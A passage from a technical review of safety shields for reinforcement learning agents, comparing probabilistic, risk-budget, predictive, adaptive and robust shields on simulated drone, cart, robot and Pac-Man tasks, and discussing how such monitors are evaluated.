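|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 10% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Slow, fast | 19% | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Fast, slow | 19% | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Fast, fast | 27.1% | Allow | Block | Block |

The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy but lets some unsafe ones through. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but blocks some that were already safe, and at the fork it blocks both shortcuts.

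Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only in the north street, and another allows it only in the south street. Others allow it with probability up to p in one street and up to 1 − p in the other.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Instead, they build shields that gradually approach saturation. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add each choice to the allowed ones if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the limit. The order of the log matters because the drone shortcut that appears first rules out the other.

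An online version builds its log while the agent is working, but updates the shield only between runs because updating it during a run would be unsafe. If the shield were updated during the drone's first flight, it would allow whichever shortcut the drone tried to take, since it would not yet have allowed the other one. That flight would be certain to enter the no-fly zone.

### Measured trade-offs

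Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: a corridor with slippery cells, power management for a battery-powered device, and two drone deliveries. The table shows results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each entry gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | Safest actions only | Limit on each step | Built online | Built from a log |
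|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5%, all | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, all | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2%, all | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

A strict shield can block many safe actions. In the corridor, the agent's own risk was already within the limit, so an ideal shield would have blocked nothing. The shield that allowed only the safest actions blocked 98% of the actions the agent proposed, while the one built from a log blocked 3%.

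The limit on each step failed to keep the total risk below 20% in two of the four tasks, but in the large drone task it was safer and more permissive than the new shields. A well-chosen limit can therefore work, but engineers have to find it by trial and error, and there is no guarantee that it will work for another agent.

The shields built from a log also suit some agents better than others. Each log contained a million steps by the agent that the shield then monitored. In the small drone task, the shield for an agent that chose at random allowed 72% of actions, no more than the strictest shield did. Random choices rarely produce the same history twice, which may explain why the log helped so little. A simpler version that ignores the history allowed 81%.

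The optimistic shield had no advantage over the limit on each step in these tasks, and the pessimistic one allowed no more than the strictest shield. The log-based shields also need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes, but even the slowest handled about 700 decisions a second.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

A shield can avoid the dilemma at the fork if the agent gives it more information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget, which starts at the total probability of failure that the rule allows. With each action, the agent declares a new budget for every state the action could lead to. The shield accepts the declaration on two conditions:

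- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No budget may be lower than the smallest probability of failure that the agent can achieve from that state. For a state that is itself a failure, this is 1.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to environments whose probabilities are known only within a range. Its main result is that the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The drone at the fork shows that this result is compatible with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The drone starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the wind determines where it goes.

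| Budget in the north street | Budget in the south street | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Accept: shortcut allowed in the north only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Accept: shortcut allowed in the south only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept: shortcut allowed half the time in each |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |

The "north only" policy declares (1, 0), and "south only" declares (0, 1). The reckless policy would need to declare (1, 1), which the shield rejects. If it declares (1, 0) instead, the shield blocks the shortcut in the south street. The declaration gives the shield information it couldn't observe before about how much risk the agent would take in the street it didn't enter. In effect, the agent chooses which of the saturated shields will apply to it.

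The theorem of Heck and colleagues still holds for any shield that receives only the agent's past and proposed actions. Risk budgets avoid it by requiring the agent to declare a budget as well. An ordinary policy doesn't do this, so engineers can't simply add the shield to a finished policy. A poor declaration also leads to false refusals. If the drone declares (0, 1) and then tries to take the shortcut in the north street, the shield blocks a choice that it could have allowed.

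The claim that the shield allows every safe policy also has conditions. The proof shows that for every safe policy, the shield allows some policy that earns at least as much reward, apart from a small loss. The loss is zero if the shield uses the exact minimum probabilities of failure. If its estimates of these probabilities are too high by at most 0.001, and the estimate for the starting state is 0.049 below the limit, the loss is at most 4% of the largest total reward possible in a run.

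When a shield uses a safety abstraction, the proof also requires that the full history can always be worked out from the abstract one. A feature that has no effect on the danger can still matter if the agent's choice of risks depends on it. Suppose half of a drone's deliveries are urgent, and the drone takes a shortcut with a 20% risk only for those. Its total risk is 10%, but a shield whose model leaves out urgency can't confirm this, because the model doesn't include how often deliveries are urgent.

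Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the budgets on a data-streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every task. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tasks, and much more slowly in two with a field of lava. In those two, the unshielded agent quickly learned to walk straight ahead, while the shielded one had to find a safer way across or around.

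### Risk budgets without a model

These budget methods require at least rough estimates of the probability of each outcome. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that learns from experience instead. It limits the average total cost of a run rather than the probability of failure. A neural network called the cost critic estimates the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action, and a backup policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest estimates.

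The agent proposes a plan, which consists of two possible actions with a probability and a budget for each. If the plan is too costly for the current budget, ProSh mixes in the backup action just often enough to make it affordable. If future costs count as much as present ones, the backup action's share is

λ = (t − x)/(t − b),

where t is the expected cost of the plan, x is the current budget and b is the estimated cost of the backup action. Suppose the agent wants to take an action that costs 1, the backup action costs nothing and the budget is 0.5. Then λ = 0.5, so the agent takes each action half the time. A shield that allowed no risk would block the costly action completely.

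The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. The average cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget, Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, the second term is 20, which is twice the cost limit of 10 in most of the tests. In practice, nobody knows the critic's largest error, and it is likely to be greatest early in training.

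ProSh also can't divide a budget as freely as the methods that use a model. The agent sets a budget for each action, and a fixed formula spreads it over the possible outcomes. At the drone's fork, the formula gives both streets a budget of 0.5, so the drone can't save its whole budget for the street with the better shortcut. For this reason, ProSh has been proven to reach the best safe policy only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome. The researchers suggest that the agent could learn which outcomes are most worth a risk.

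The tests of ProSh covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period on two where a robot has to circle inside a boundary. On the other two, where a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, its average cost stayed near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it, and ProSh earned less reward than two less safe methods. PPO-Saute, a method that tracks the remaining cost budget but doesn't let the agent divide it, was safer on these two tasks but earned almost no reward. On one of the speed-limit tasks, it was safe and earned the most reward of any method.

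### What replaces a blocked action

A poor replacement for a blocked action can keep the agent from finishing its task. Monitors that stop the agent, pick a safe action at random, or pick the safe action closest to the proposed one do so without checking whether the replacement helps with the task. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, but the agent learned that ranking in training, so it may be wrong if the environment has changed.

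*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that plans the replacement. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment, which it uses to practise. The shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, it doesn't interfere.
2. Otherwise, it makes a temporary copy of the Q-values for all nearby states.
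3. It simulates many moves in those states, replaces any unsafe move with the fallback, and updates the copy with the results.
4. The agent usually takes the action with the highest updated value and occasionally a random one, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop. The shield still replaces this action if it is unsafe.

The copy accounts for the shield's interventions. If a route leads to a place where the shield would keep stopping the agent, the route's value falls and another route becomes more attractive.

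The researchers trained an agent in two small grid worlds and then changed each one. In the first, new obstacles blocked the usual path. In the second, a gate on the path stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the length of the agent's route relative to the shortest safe one, averaged over several starting positions.

| Method | Blocked path | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever an action is unsafe | Never arrived | 1.00 |
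| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| No shield, agent retrained in the changed world | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Stopping worked better than any other response at the gate but worse than any other at the blocked path. An agent that waits at the gate is already there when it opens, but walking round would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later. The predictive shield did well in both worlds without retraining. Looking one step further ahead shortened the routes slightly, but in the world with the blocked path it raised the computing time from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per step.

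The method finds the best safe route only if the obstacles stay still and the shield looks far enough ahead. When obstacles move, any prediction has to be cautious, because an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of these small grids. A shield that rules out all 25 may leave few moves to choose from.

### What false refusals cost

A shield's permissiveness doesn't determine how much reward the agent loses. Suppose the drone's shortcut saves ten minutes in the north street and two minutes in the south street, and the drone takes every shortcut the shield allows.

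| Monitor | Average time saved | Flights that enter the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic shield | 0 minutes | 0% |
| Saturated shield that allows the south shortcut | 1 minute | 50% |
| Equal budgets, as in ProSh | 3 minutes | 50% |
| Saturated shield that allows the north shortcut | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Budgets chosen by the agent | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Optimistic shield (breaks the rule) | 6 minutes | 100% |

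Both saturated shields are as permissive as a safe shield can be, but one saves five times as much time as the other. Heck and colleagues measured only the share of actions that each shield allowed, so their results don't show how much reward the blocked actions would have earned. A shield built from a log could easily use up the allowed risk on choices of little value because the agent made them first. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early choices with another shield. With the budget method, the agent instead learns where a risk is worth taking, because it chooses the budgets to maximize its reward.

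The maze study by Mootz and colleagues also shows that the number of safe actions a filter refuses doesn't fully measure how much it hinders the task. The filter with exact positions refused only slightly fewer safe actions than the one on the planner latent, but the ball reached its goal almost twice as often. Refusing safe actions on the only route to the goal can make the task impossible, whereas refusing them in a dead end has little effect.

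## What to do when the environment's physics are unknown or change

Many monitors rely on a model of how the environment responds to actions, but engineers often don't know this in advance. For example, a delivery robot may carry an unusually heavy load or cross a freshly mopped floor. A monitor can estimate the physics from the robot's recent experience and adapt, or it can guard against all the physics that engineers consider plausible.

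Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 m/s, and its deceleration under full braking could be between 0.5 and 1 m/s². A cautious monitor uses 0.5 and requires a gap of 4 m. An adaptive monitor that estimates 0.8 ± 0.1 uses 0.7 and requires 2²/(2 × 0.7), or about 2.9 m. The table shows what happens if the cart starts braking fully at exactly the gap its monitor requires.

| True braking | Cautious monitor (4 m) | Adaptive monitor (2.9 m) |
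|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | Stops 2 m short | Stops 0.9 m short |
| 0.8 m/s² | Stops 1.5 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.7 m/s² | Stops 1.1 m short | Just stops in time |
| 0.5 m/s² | Just stops in time | Hits the block at 1.1 m/s |

A safety filter designed for the worst case can keep a system much farther from danger than necessary. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a car's cruise control with an unknown resistance force. The average clearance was 6.27 m with a worst-case filter and 0.53 m with an adaptive one, and both stayed safe. Adaptation doesn't always save this much space. In a simulation in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025), an older adaptive filter and a worst-case filter both became more cautious when the system's mass was also unknown.

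### Estimating hidden friction and mass

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) presents a shield for robots whose friction, mass and other physical properties vary between episodes. These hidden parameters affect how the robot moves, but it can't measure them.

The shield predicts the robot's next state with a function encoder, a set of neural networks g₁ to gₖ called basis functions. The prediction is a weighted sum:

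ŝₜ₊₁ = b₁g₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + bₖgₖ(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the current state and aₜ the action. The researchers train the basis functions in advance on recordings made under many different physical conditions. While the robot is running, only the weights b₁ to bₖ change. The shield chooses them by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between the predicted and observed next states in recent transitions. This is a small calculation that requires no retraining.

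The cart can illustrate the fitting step with a single basis function. Let u be the brake command, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the cart loses b × u of speed per second. It loses 0.78 m/s in one second of full braking and 0.41 m/s in one second of half braking. The least-squares weight is

b = (1 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.41)/(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.79 m/s².

If the cart hasn't braked yet, u is 0 in every transition, so any value of b fits the data equally well. A robot can therefore learn about grip only from actions whose effects depend on it, such as braking.

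In the real method, the weights together compactly describe the current physics, and the policy receives them as an extra input. A single weight needn't correspond to any one property, such as friction. By comparison, the robot dog's disturbance limit only measures how far off the robot's predictions are and doesn't correct them.

### A margin that separates the robot from its surroundings

Kwon and colleagues define safety with a margin ν(e(s), E):

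- e(s) extracts the agent's safety features, such as its position, from the state s.
- E contains the environment features, such as the positions of obstacles.
- ν turns the two into one number, which is positive if the state is safe and zero or negative if it breaks the rule.

| Task | e(s) | E | ν(e(s), E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Robot's position | Obstacle positions X₁, X₂, … | Distance to the nearest Xᵢ, minus a required clearance |
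| Stay in a permitted area | Robot's position | The permitted area | Distance to the outside of the area, minus a small tolerance |

Friction and mass appear in neither e(s) nor E and affect the margin only through the predicted next state. E describes where the dangers are, the weights describe how the world responds to actions, and ν defines what counts as failure. An engineer can change the required clearance without retraining the function encoder. These roles aren't fully separate, however, because the robot's state includes its obstacle readings, so the function encoder has to predict both the robot's motion and the next value of E.

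At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the current margin is larger than L·Δ, where Δ exceeds the most that the agent's features can change in one step, and L is the most that ν can change per unit of change in its inputs. If so, no action can break the rule at the next step, and the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy.
3. It predicts the next state for each candidate.
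4. It gives each candidate the score ν(e(ŝ), Ê) − 2LΓ, where Ê is the predicted value of E and Γ is an error allowance from adaptive conformal prediction. The factor of 2 covers errors in both the robot's features and the environment's.
5. It picks at random from the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest one.

For distances, L is 1. If the required clearance is 0.2 m and Γ is 0.1 m, an action that would leave the robot 0.5 m from an obstacle scores 0.5 − 0.2 − 2(0.1) = 0.1 and passes. If recent predictions have been worse and Γ is 0.2 m, the same action scores 0.5 − 0.2 − 2(0.2) = −0.1 and fails.

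The check in step 1 accounts only for the robot's own movement, so designers would have to enlarge Δ if obstacles can move too. It also leaves out braking distance, so it may let the cart continue when it is already too late to stop. Kwon and colleagues usually look only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate. Designers could subtract the braking distance from the margin, but that distance depends on the hidden friction.

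### What the bound promises

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps that break the rule is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is the average share of steps at which no action has a positive score. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.1, the limit is about 12%. It falls to 2% only if a safe action is always available, and the theorem doesn't ensure this. A shield that lets the cart get too close to the block increases ε̄.

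The proof assumes that prediction errors stay within Γ as often as intended, that ν changes smoothly, and that the shield draws enough candidates to find a safe action if one exists. It also assumes that the robot's state reveals the obstacles' positions. In the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects prediction errors and applies no conformal allowance, so it offers the least protection when it has the least data on the current physics.

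### Tests with unfamiliar physics

The main tests used two simulated robots, Point and Car, in four Safety Gymnasium tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in circles. Each episode multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests on unseen physics used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and three of the tasks had two extra hazards.

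The full method combines the shield with a change to training that discourages actions with high expected safety costs. The six comparison algorithms received the true hidden parameters, while the shielded agents had to infer them. On unseen physics, the full method balanced reward and safety well in all four tasks. Two comparison algorithms also had few violations but earned less reward, and the others varied widely.

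More detailed results from training are less consistent. The table shows the percentage of steps that broke the rule with RCPO, the learning algorithm that the full method builds on, and with the full method itself. The ranges cover four versions, which drew 5, 10, 20 or 50 candidate actions.

| Task | RCPO: Point | Full method: Point | RCPO: Car | Full method: Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2.50 | 1.96–2.34 | 2.23 | 1.84–2.65 |
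| Button | 1.69 | 1.58–2.43 | 1.89 | 1.52–1.99 |
| Push | 0.63 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Circle | 2.47 | 1.38–2.16 | 1.58 | 1.28–1.88 |

The full method had fewer violations than RCPO in 19 of the 32 comparisons and more in 13. Kwon and colleagues attribute the uneven results to prediction errors and to chance in drawing the candidates. RCPO alone already had a violation rate below 2% in five of the eight cases, so even at its best value, the theoretical bound would not guarantee an improvement in those cases.

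With another learning algorithm, PPO-Lag, violations in the Point robot's circle task fell from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. Most of this drop came from the change to training, since that change at the same weight reduced violations to 2.2% without the shield.

The function encoder predicted next states under unseen physics about as accurately as models that received the true parameters. When a transformer that read the robot's recent history replaced the function encoder, the same shield allowed more violations and the agent earned less reward. The full method took 5% to 45% more time per episode than RCPO alone.

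Giving an algorithm the physics parameters also doesn't ensure safe behaviour. When the researchers varied these parameters and gave the comparison algorithms their values, the Point robot's total safety cost during training was still more than twice as high as with fixed parameters.

All of these tests were simulations in which the physics stayed the same throughout each episode, so they don't show what happens when a robot drives from a dry floor onto a wet one. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that uses recent transitions to infer changes in load, contact or friction during operation. Like the robot dog's disturbance limit, the filter can respond only once the robot has reached the new conditions.

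### Guarding against every plausible probability

A cautious shield can be built without knowing the environment's true physics. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a robust Markov decision process, which gives each action in each state a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single value for each outcome. The paper's method learns these sets from samples.

If the wind has pushed the drone off course in 5 of 100 moves, the best single estimate of the probability of a push on any move is 5%. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a probability estimated from counts, runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. After 50 pushes in 1,000 moves, the interval narrows to 3.7%–6.5%.

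The shield then searches backwards for the worst case:

β(s) = minₐ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′)β(s′),

where β(s) is 1 if s breaks the rule, and P ranges over the set of possible probabilities for action a in state s. This resembles the earlier formula for a probabilistic shield, but it lets an opponent choose the most harmful probabilities in each set. Flying north from cell 3A leads to a collision only if the wind pushes the drone twice. The table shows what a shield with a limit of 1% would do.

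| Data | Risk from the single estimate | Worst-case risk | Single-estimate shield | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pushes in 100 moves | 0.25% | 1.3% | Allow | Refuse |
| 50 pushes in 1,000 moves | 0.25% | 0.4% | Allow | Allow |

The true probabilities have to lie within all the intervals at once, so each interval must hold with much more than 95% confidence. If a model has 1,000 transitions and the researchers accept a 5% chance of any error, each interval may have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong. For an outcome that never occurred in 100 trials, this raises the interval's upper limit from 3.6% to about 10%.

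Samples alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible, so the researchers assume either that they know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a certain minimum probability.

The resulting guarantee involves two probabilities. With 95% confidence, the intervals contain all the true values. If they do, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit, which the shield enforces with risk budgets. Heck and colleagues note that a formal guarantee of a learned model's accuracy would let their own shields provably ensure safety too.

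The opponent in the proof may choose different probabilities at every step, so the guarantee still holds when the physics change, as long as the probabilities stay within the intervals. But intervals learned on a calm day describe only that day's wind, and collecting more samples in the same conditions makes them narrower. To cover stormy days, engineers have to widen the intervals or include samples from storms.

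### How shields built on single estimates failed

The researchers compared shields on two versions each of a data-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, then built one shield from single estimates of the transition probabilities and two from intervals. For one of the interval shields, they specified in advance which transitions were possible. A fourth shield used the exact probabilities for comparison.

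With small and medium samples, the single-estimate shield often fell short of the required safety level, although its agents earned high rewards in environments such as Pac-Man. The shield treats an estimate from 10 samples as if it were exact. An action that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of showing no failures in 10 trials, and the shield would then assign it zero risk.

Every interval shield that the researchers could build met the safety requirement. Agents with these shields earned less reward when the samples were small, but came close to those with the exact model as the samples grew. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent sometimes slips, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. It is safe if the monitor does not start in such a case, but an engineer then has to find more data or accept more risk.

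Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. A policy that fails 10% of the time would get through 15 episodes without a failure about a fifth of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the single-estimate shield's large errors than of a 5% limit for the interval shields. The proof is stronger evidence for that limit.

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. The shield's Pac-Man model has 4,624 states, so collecting 20,000 samples for just one action in each state would require more than 92 million moves. A simulator can run that many, but a real robot can't repeatedly practise dangerous actions beside a person.

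*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead collects samples while the agent trains and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Suppose the samples so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never gathers the data that might show the action is safe. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it, but the true risk may be 30%. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known and that the environment doesn't change.

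### Proofs that allow for later measurements

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Engineers prove once that a shield is safe for any values of the unknown physical quantities within adjustable limits. The shield starts with wide limits and narrows them as measurements arrive, without needing a new proof.

The main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, θ_low is the lower limit on θ and φ_high is the upper limit on φ, the train can brake at a rate of at least θ_low·B − φ_high. The proof requires that

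x + v²/(2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e,

where x is the train's position and v its speed. This is the cart's braking formula with the unknown rate replaced by a guaranteed minimum. Narrower limits can only shorten the calculated stopping distance, so new knowledge never makes a state that the shield has accepted count as unsafe.

The cart could start with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s² and demand 4 m. Suppose it then measures its braking rate n times, with an average of 0.8 m/s² and normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the engineers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the new limit is wrong, the limit is

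0.8 − 4.75 × 0.2/√n.

| Measurements | Calculated limit | Limit the shield uses | Gap it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 4 m |
| 25 | 0.61 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² | 3.3 m |
| 100 | 0.705 m/s² | 0.705 m/s² | 2.8 m |

With 100 measurements, the cart gets about the same gap as it did with the adaptive monitor at the start of this section, but with a stated probability of error.

Each update to the shield's limits uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the engineers accept. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its latest limits. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it has to decide without seeing their values. Otherwise, it could keep only the measurements that made the brakes look strong. The shield also never uses the same measurement in more than one control step.

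Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average share of unsafe steps, but it holds only if the equations and the assumed measurement noise are correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires less knowledge of the equations. Its shield learns the physics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range for each prediction. Feng and colleagues object to this kind of method because its guarantees depend on assumptions that are almost impossible to check by experiment.

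### Results with narrowing limits

Feng and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated case studies, one with two settings. The fixed shield in the table uses the same kind of proof but never narrows its limits. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
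| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any run. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed one lost, and it added at most 15% to training time. The simulated environments followed the shields' equations, so the lack of crashes supports the proofs and the software but doesn't show what happens when the equations are wrong.

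In the bridge task, the robot does not initially know where it can cross the river safely. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never confirm where the bridge was, so it never learned to cross. Unlike a fixed monitor, an adaptive one can therefore give an agent a reason to seek information.

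Writing such a shield takes expertise. Software completed 27 of the 32 proofs required for the case studies with little or no help. An experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour.

### When the floor changes under the robot

The basic train shield assumes that θ and φ never change. If the cart learns on a dry floor that it can brake at 0.7 m/s² and then reaches a wet patch, its shield will still use the dry-floor limit.

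In one version, Feng and colleagues allow the track's slope to vary. The designers specify a constant k, the most that the slope's effect on acceleration can change per metre. A measurement then gives an upper limit on this effect, which rises by k for every metre the train moves from where the measurement was taken. This works well for railway tracks, which bend gradually. A puddle has a sharp edge, so k would have to be very large, and a measurement from a metre back would be almost useless.

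A monitor that averages recent measurements can be slow to reflect a change in the physics. Suppose it averages its last 20 braking measurements, and the true rate drops from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s² on a new floor. After five measurements there, the average is still 0.725 m/s². A shorter average would respond faster but would vary more with each noisy measurement. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) adds worst-case conditions to an adaptive controller, so the filter allows for the gap between the real system and its reference model while the controller is still learning.

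The choice between adapting and assuming the worst therefore depends on whether a robot can detect a change before it needs to respond. Engineers could test this by recording how quickly grip varies along real routes and comparing that with how long the grip estimate takes to adjust. If the estimate regularly lags by more than the robot's stopping time, the monitor should assume the lowest grip on the route.

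The choice of monitor also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If unnecessary caution does 1 unit of harm per stop and a collision does 10,000, the adaptive monitor is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra collision in 10,000 stops. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 stops without a collision. Where that much testing is impossible, engineers have to rely on a proof or keep the wider margin.

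A monitor can also treat each unknown differently. Suppose a full load reduces the cart's braking by 20%. A monitor that assumes both a full load and a slippery floor uses a deceleration of 0.4 m/s² and requires a stopping distance of 5 m at 2 m/s. The load changes only at the depot, where the floor is known to have good grip, so a braking test there can show that the cart is empty. The monitor can then reduce the required distance to 4 m, while still assuming that any stretch of floor ahead might be slippery.

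## How monitors are tested

To show that a monitor prevents unsafe actions, researchers have to show that the agent would have taken unsafe actions without it. If a robot completes a hundred runs without a collision, the monitor may have prevented collisions, or the robot's policy may have avoided them on its own. Researchers therefore usually repeat the runs with and without the monitor, using the same starting positions and obstacles.

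Counting the monitor's mistakes is harder, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. In a simulator, researchers can carry out the action anyway, which is how Mootz and colleagues labelled the actions in their maze. On a real robot, this would cause the crashes the monitor is meant to prevent. Researchers therefore often replay recorded failures, as in the Jenga and tomato tests, but replays cover only the kinds of failure that someone has recorded.

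### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | Broken rules while the agent learns | Whether the agent is safe once the monitor is off |
| Violations in use | Broken rules after training | An agent that hardly moves |
| Miss rate | Share of hazards accepted | A kind of hazard that the monitor nearly always misses |
| False refusal rate | Share of safe actions blocked | Whether those actions were on the only route to the goal |
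| Intervention rate | Share of steps in which the monitor acts | Whether it was right to act |
| Task success | Share of runs that reach the goal | How close the other runs came to an accident |
| Warning time | Time from alarm to failure | Whether a response could still have worked |

Researchers count violations either by run or by time step. Suppose a robot completes 100 runs of 1,000 steps each and breaks the rule in 1% of all steps. It may have broken the rule for ten steps in every run, or spent one whole run in a forbidden area and followed the rule in all the others.

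Test results also depend on what counts as a violation. Li trained filters to keep a humanoid robot at least 1 m from obstacles, but the main results are for collisions. With both camera and lidar, the real robot rarely collided, but its closest approach to the centre of the obstacle averaged 0.68 m, so in a typical run it broke the 1 m rule.

A low intervention rate can be a bad sign. In Li's simulations, the camera filter intervened in 23% of steps and the lidar filter in 37%, but the camera filter allowed more collisions. Papers also define these rates differently. Kwon and colleagues report a "shielding rate" of 7% to 29%, which is how often the robot was close enough to danger for their shield to run its full check, not how often the shield changed an action.

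Warning time should be measured from the alarm to the last moment when a response would still work, which may be well before the failure. If an alarm sounds when the cart is 3 m from the block and moving at 2 m/s, the collision is 1.5 seconds away. On the good floor, the cart has to start braking at 2 m, so the driver has only half a second to react. On the slippery floor, it should have started braking at 4 m, so the alarm is half a second too late. An average warning time can hide such cases. In Highway Driving, for example, SMARLA's shortest warning was a single step.

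### A robot that stands still breaks few rules

A monitor that blocked every movement would have a nearly perfect safety record, but the agent would never finish its task. Scarbro and Mangal's conformal shield came close to this on the simulated taxiway, where only 2% of runs finished the task at the shield's safest setting. In the maze, the two filters with the fewest collisions also stopped the ball short of its goal most often. Researchers can show this tradeoff by reporting the shares of runs that succeeded, failed and stopped.

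They should also compare monitors at the same miss rate, because lowering a filter's threshold can make it look safer and raising it can make it look more permissive. The table shows what share of safe actions the maze filters refused at each miss rate that Mootz and colleagues allowed.

| Allowed miss rate | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
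| 1% | 40% | 43% | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 7% |

If one team tests the planner latent at 5% and another tests the safety latent at 1%, both will report that their filter refuses about a fifth of safe actions, although one filter may miss five times as many hazards as the other.

A filter's results depend partly on which examples are used to calibrate it. Mootz and colleagues repeated the calibration 200 times at the 2% level with different hazards. In the middle 80% of repeats, the filter on the safety latent blocked 14% to 18% of safe actions, and the one on the planner latent blocked 26% to 34%. The difference between the filters is therefore too large for the choice of examples to explain.

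### Mapping where a filter intervenes

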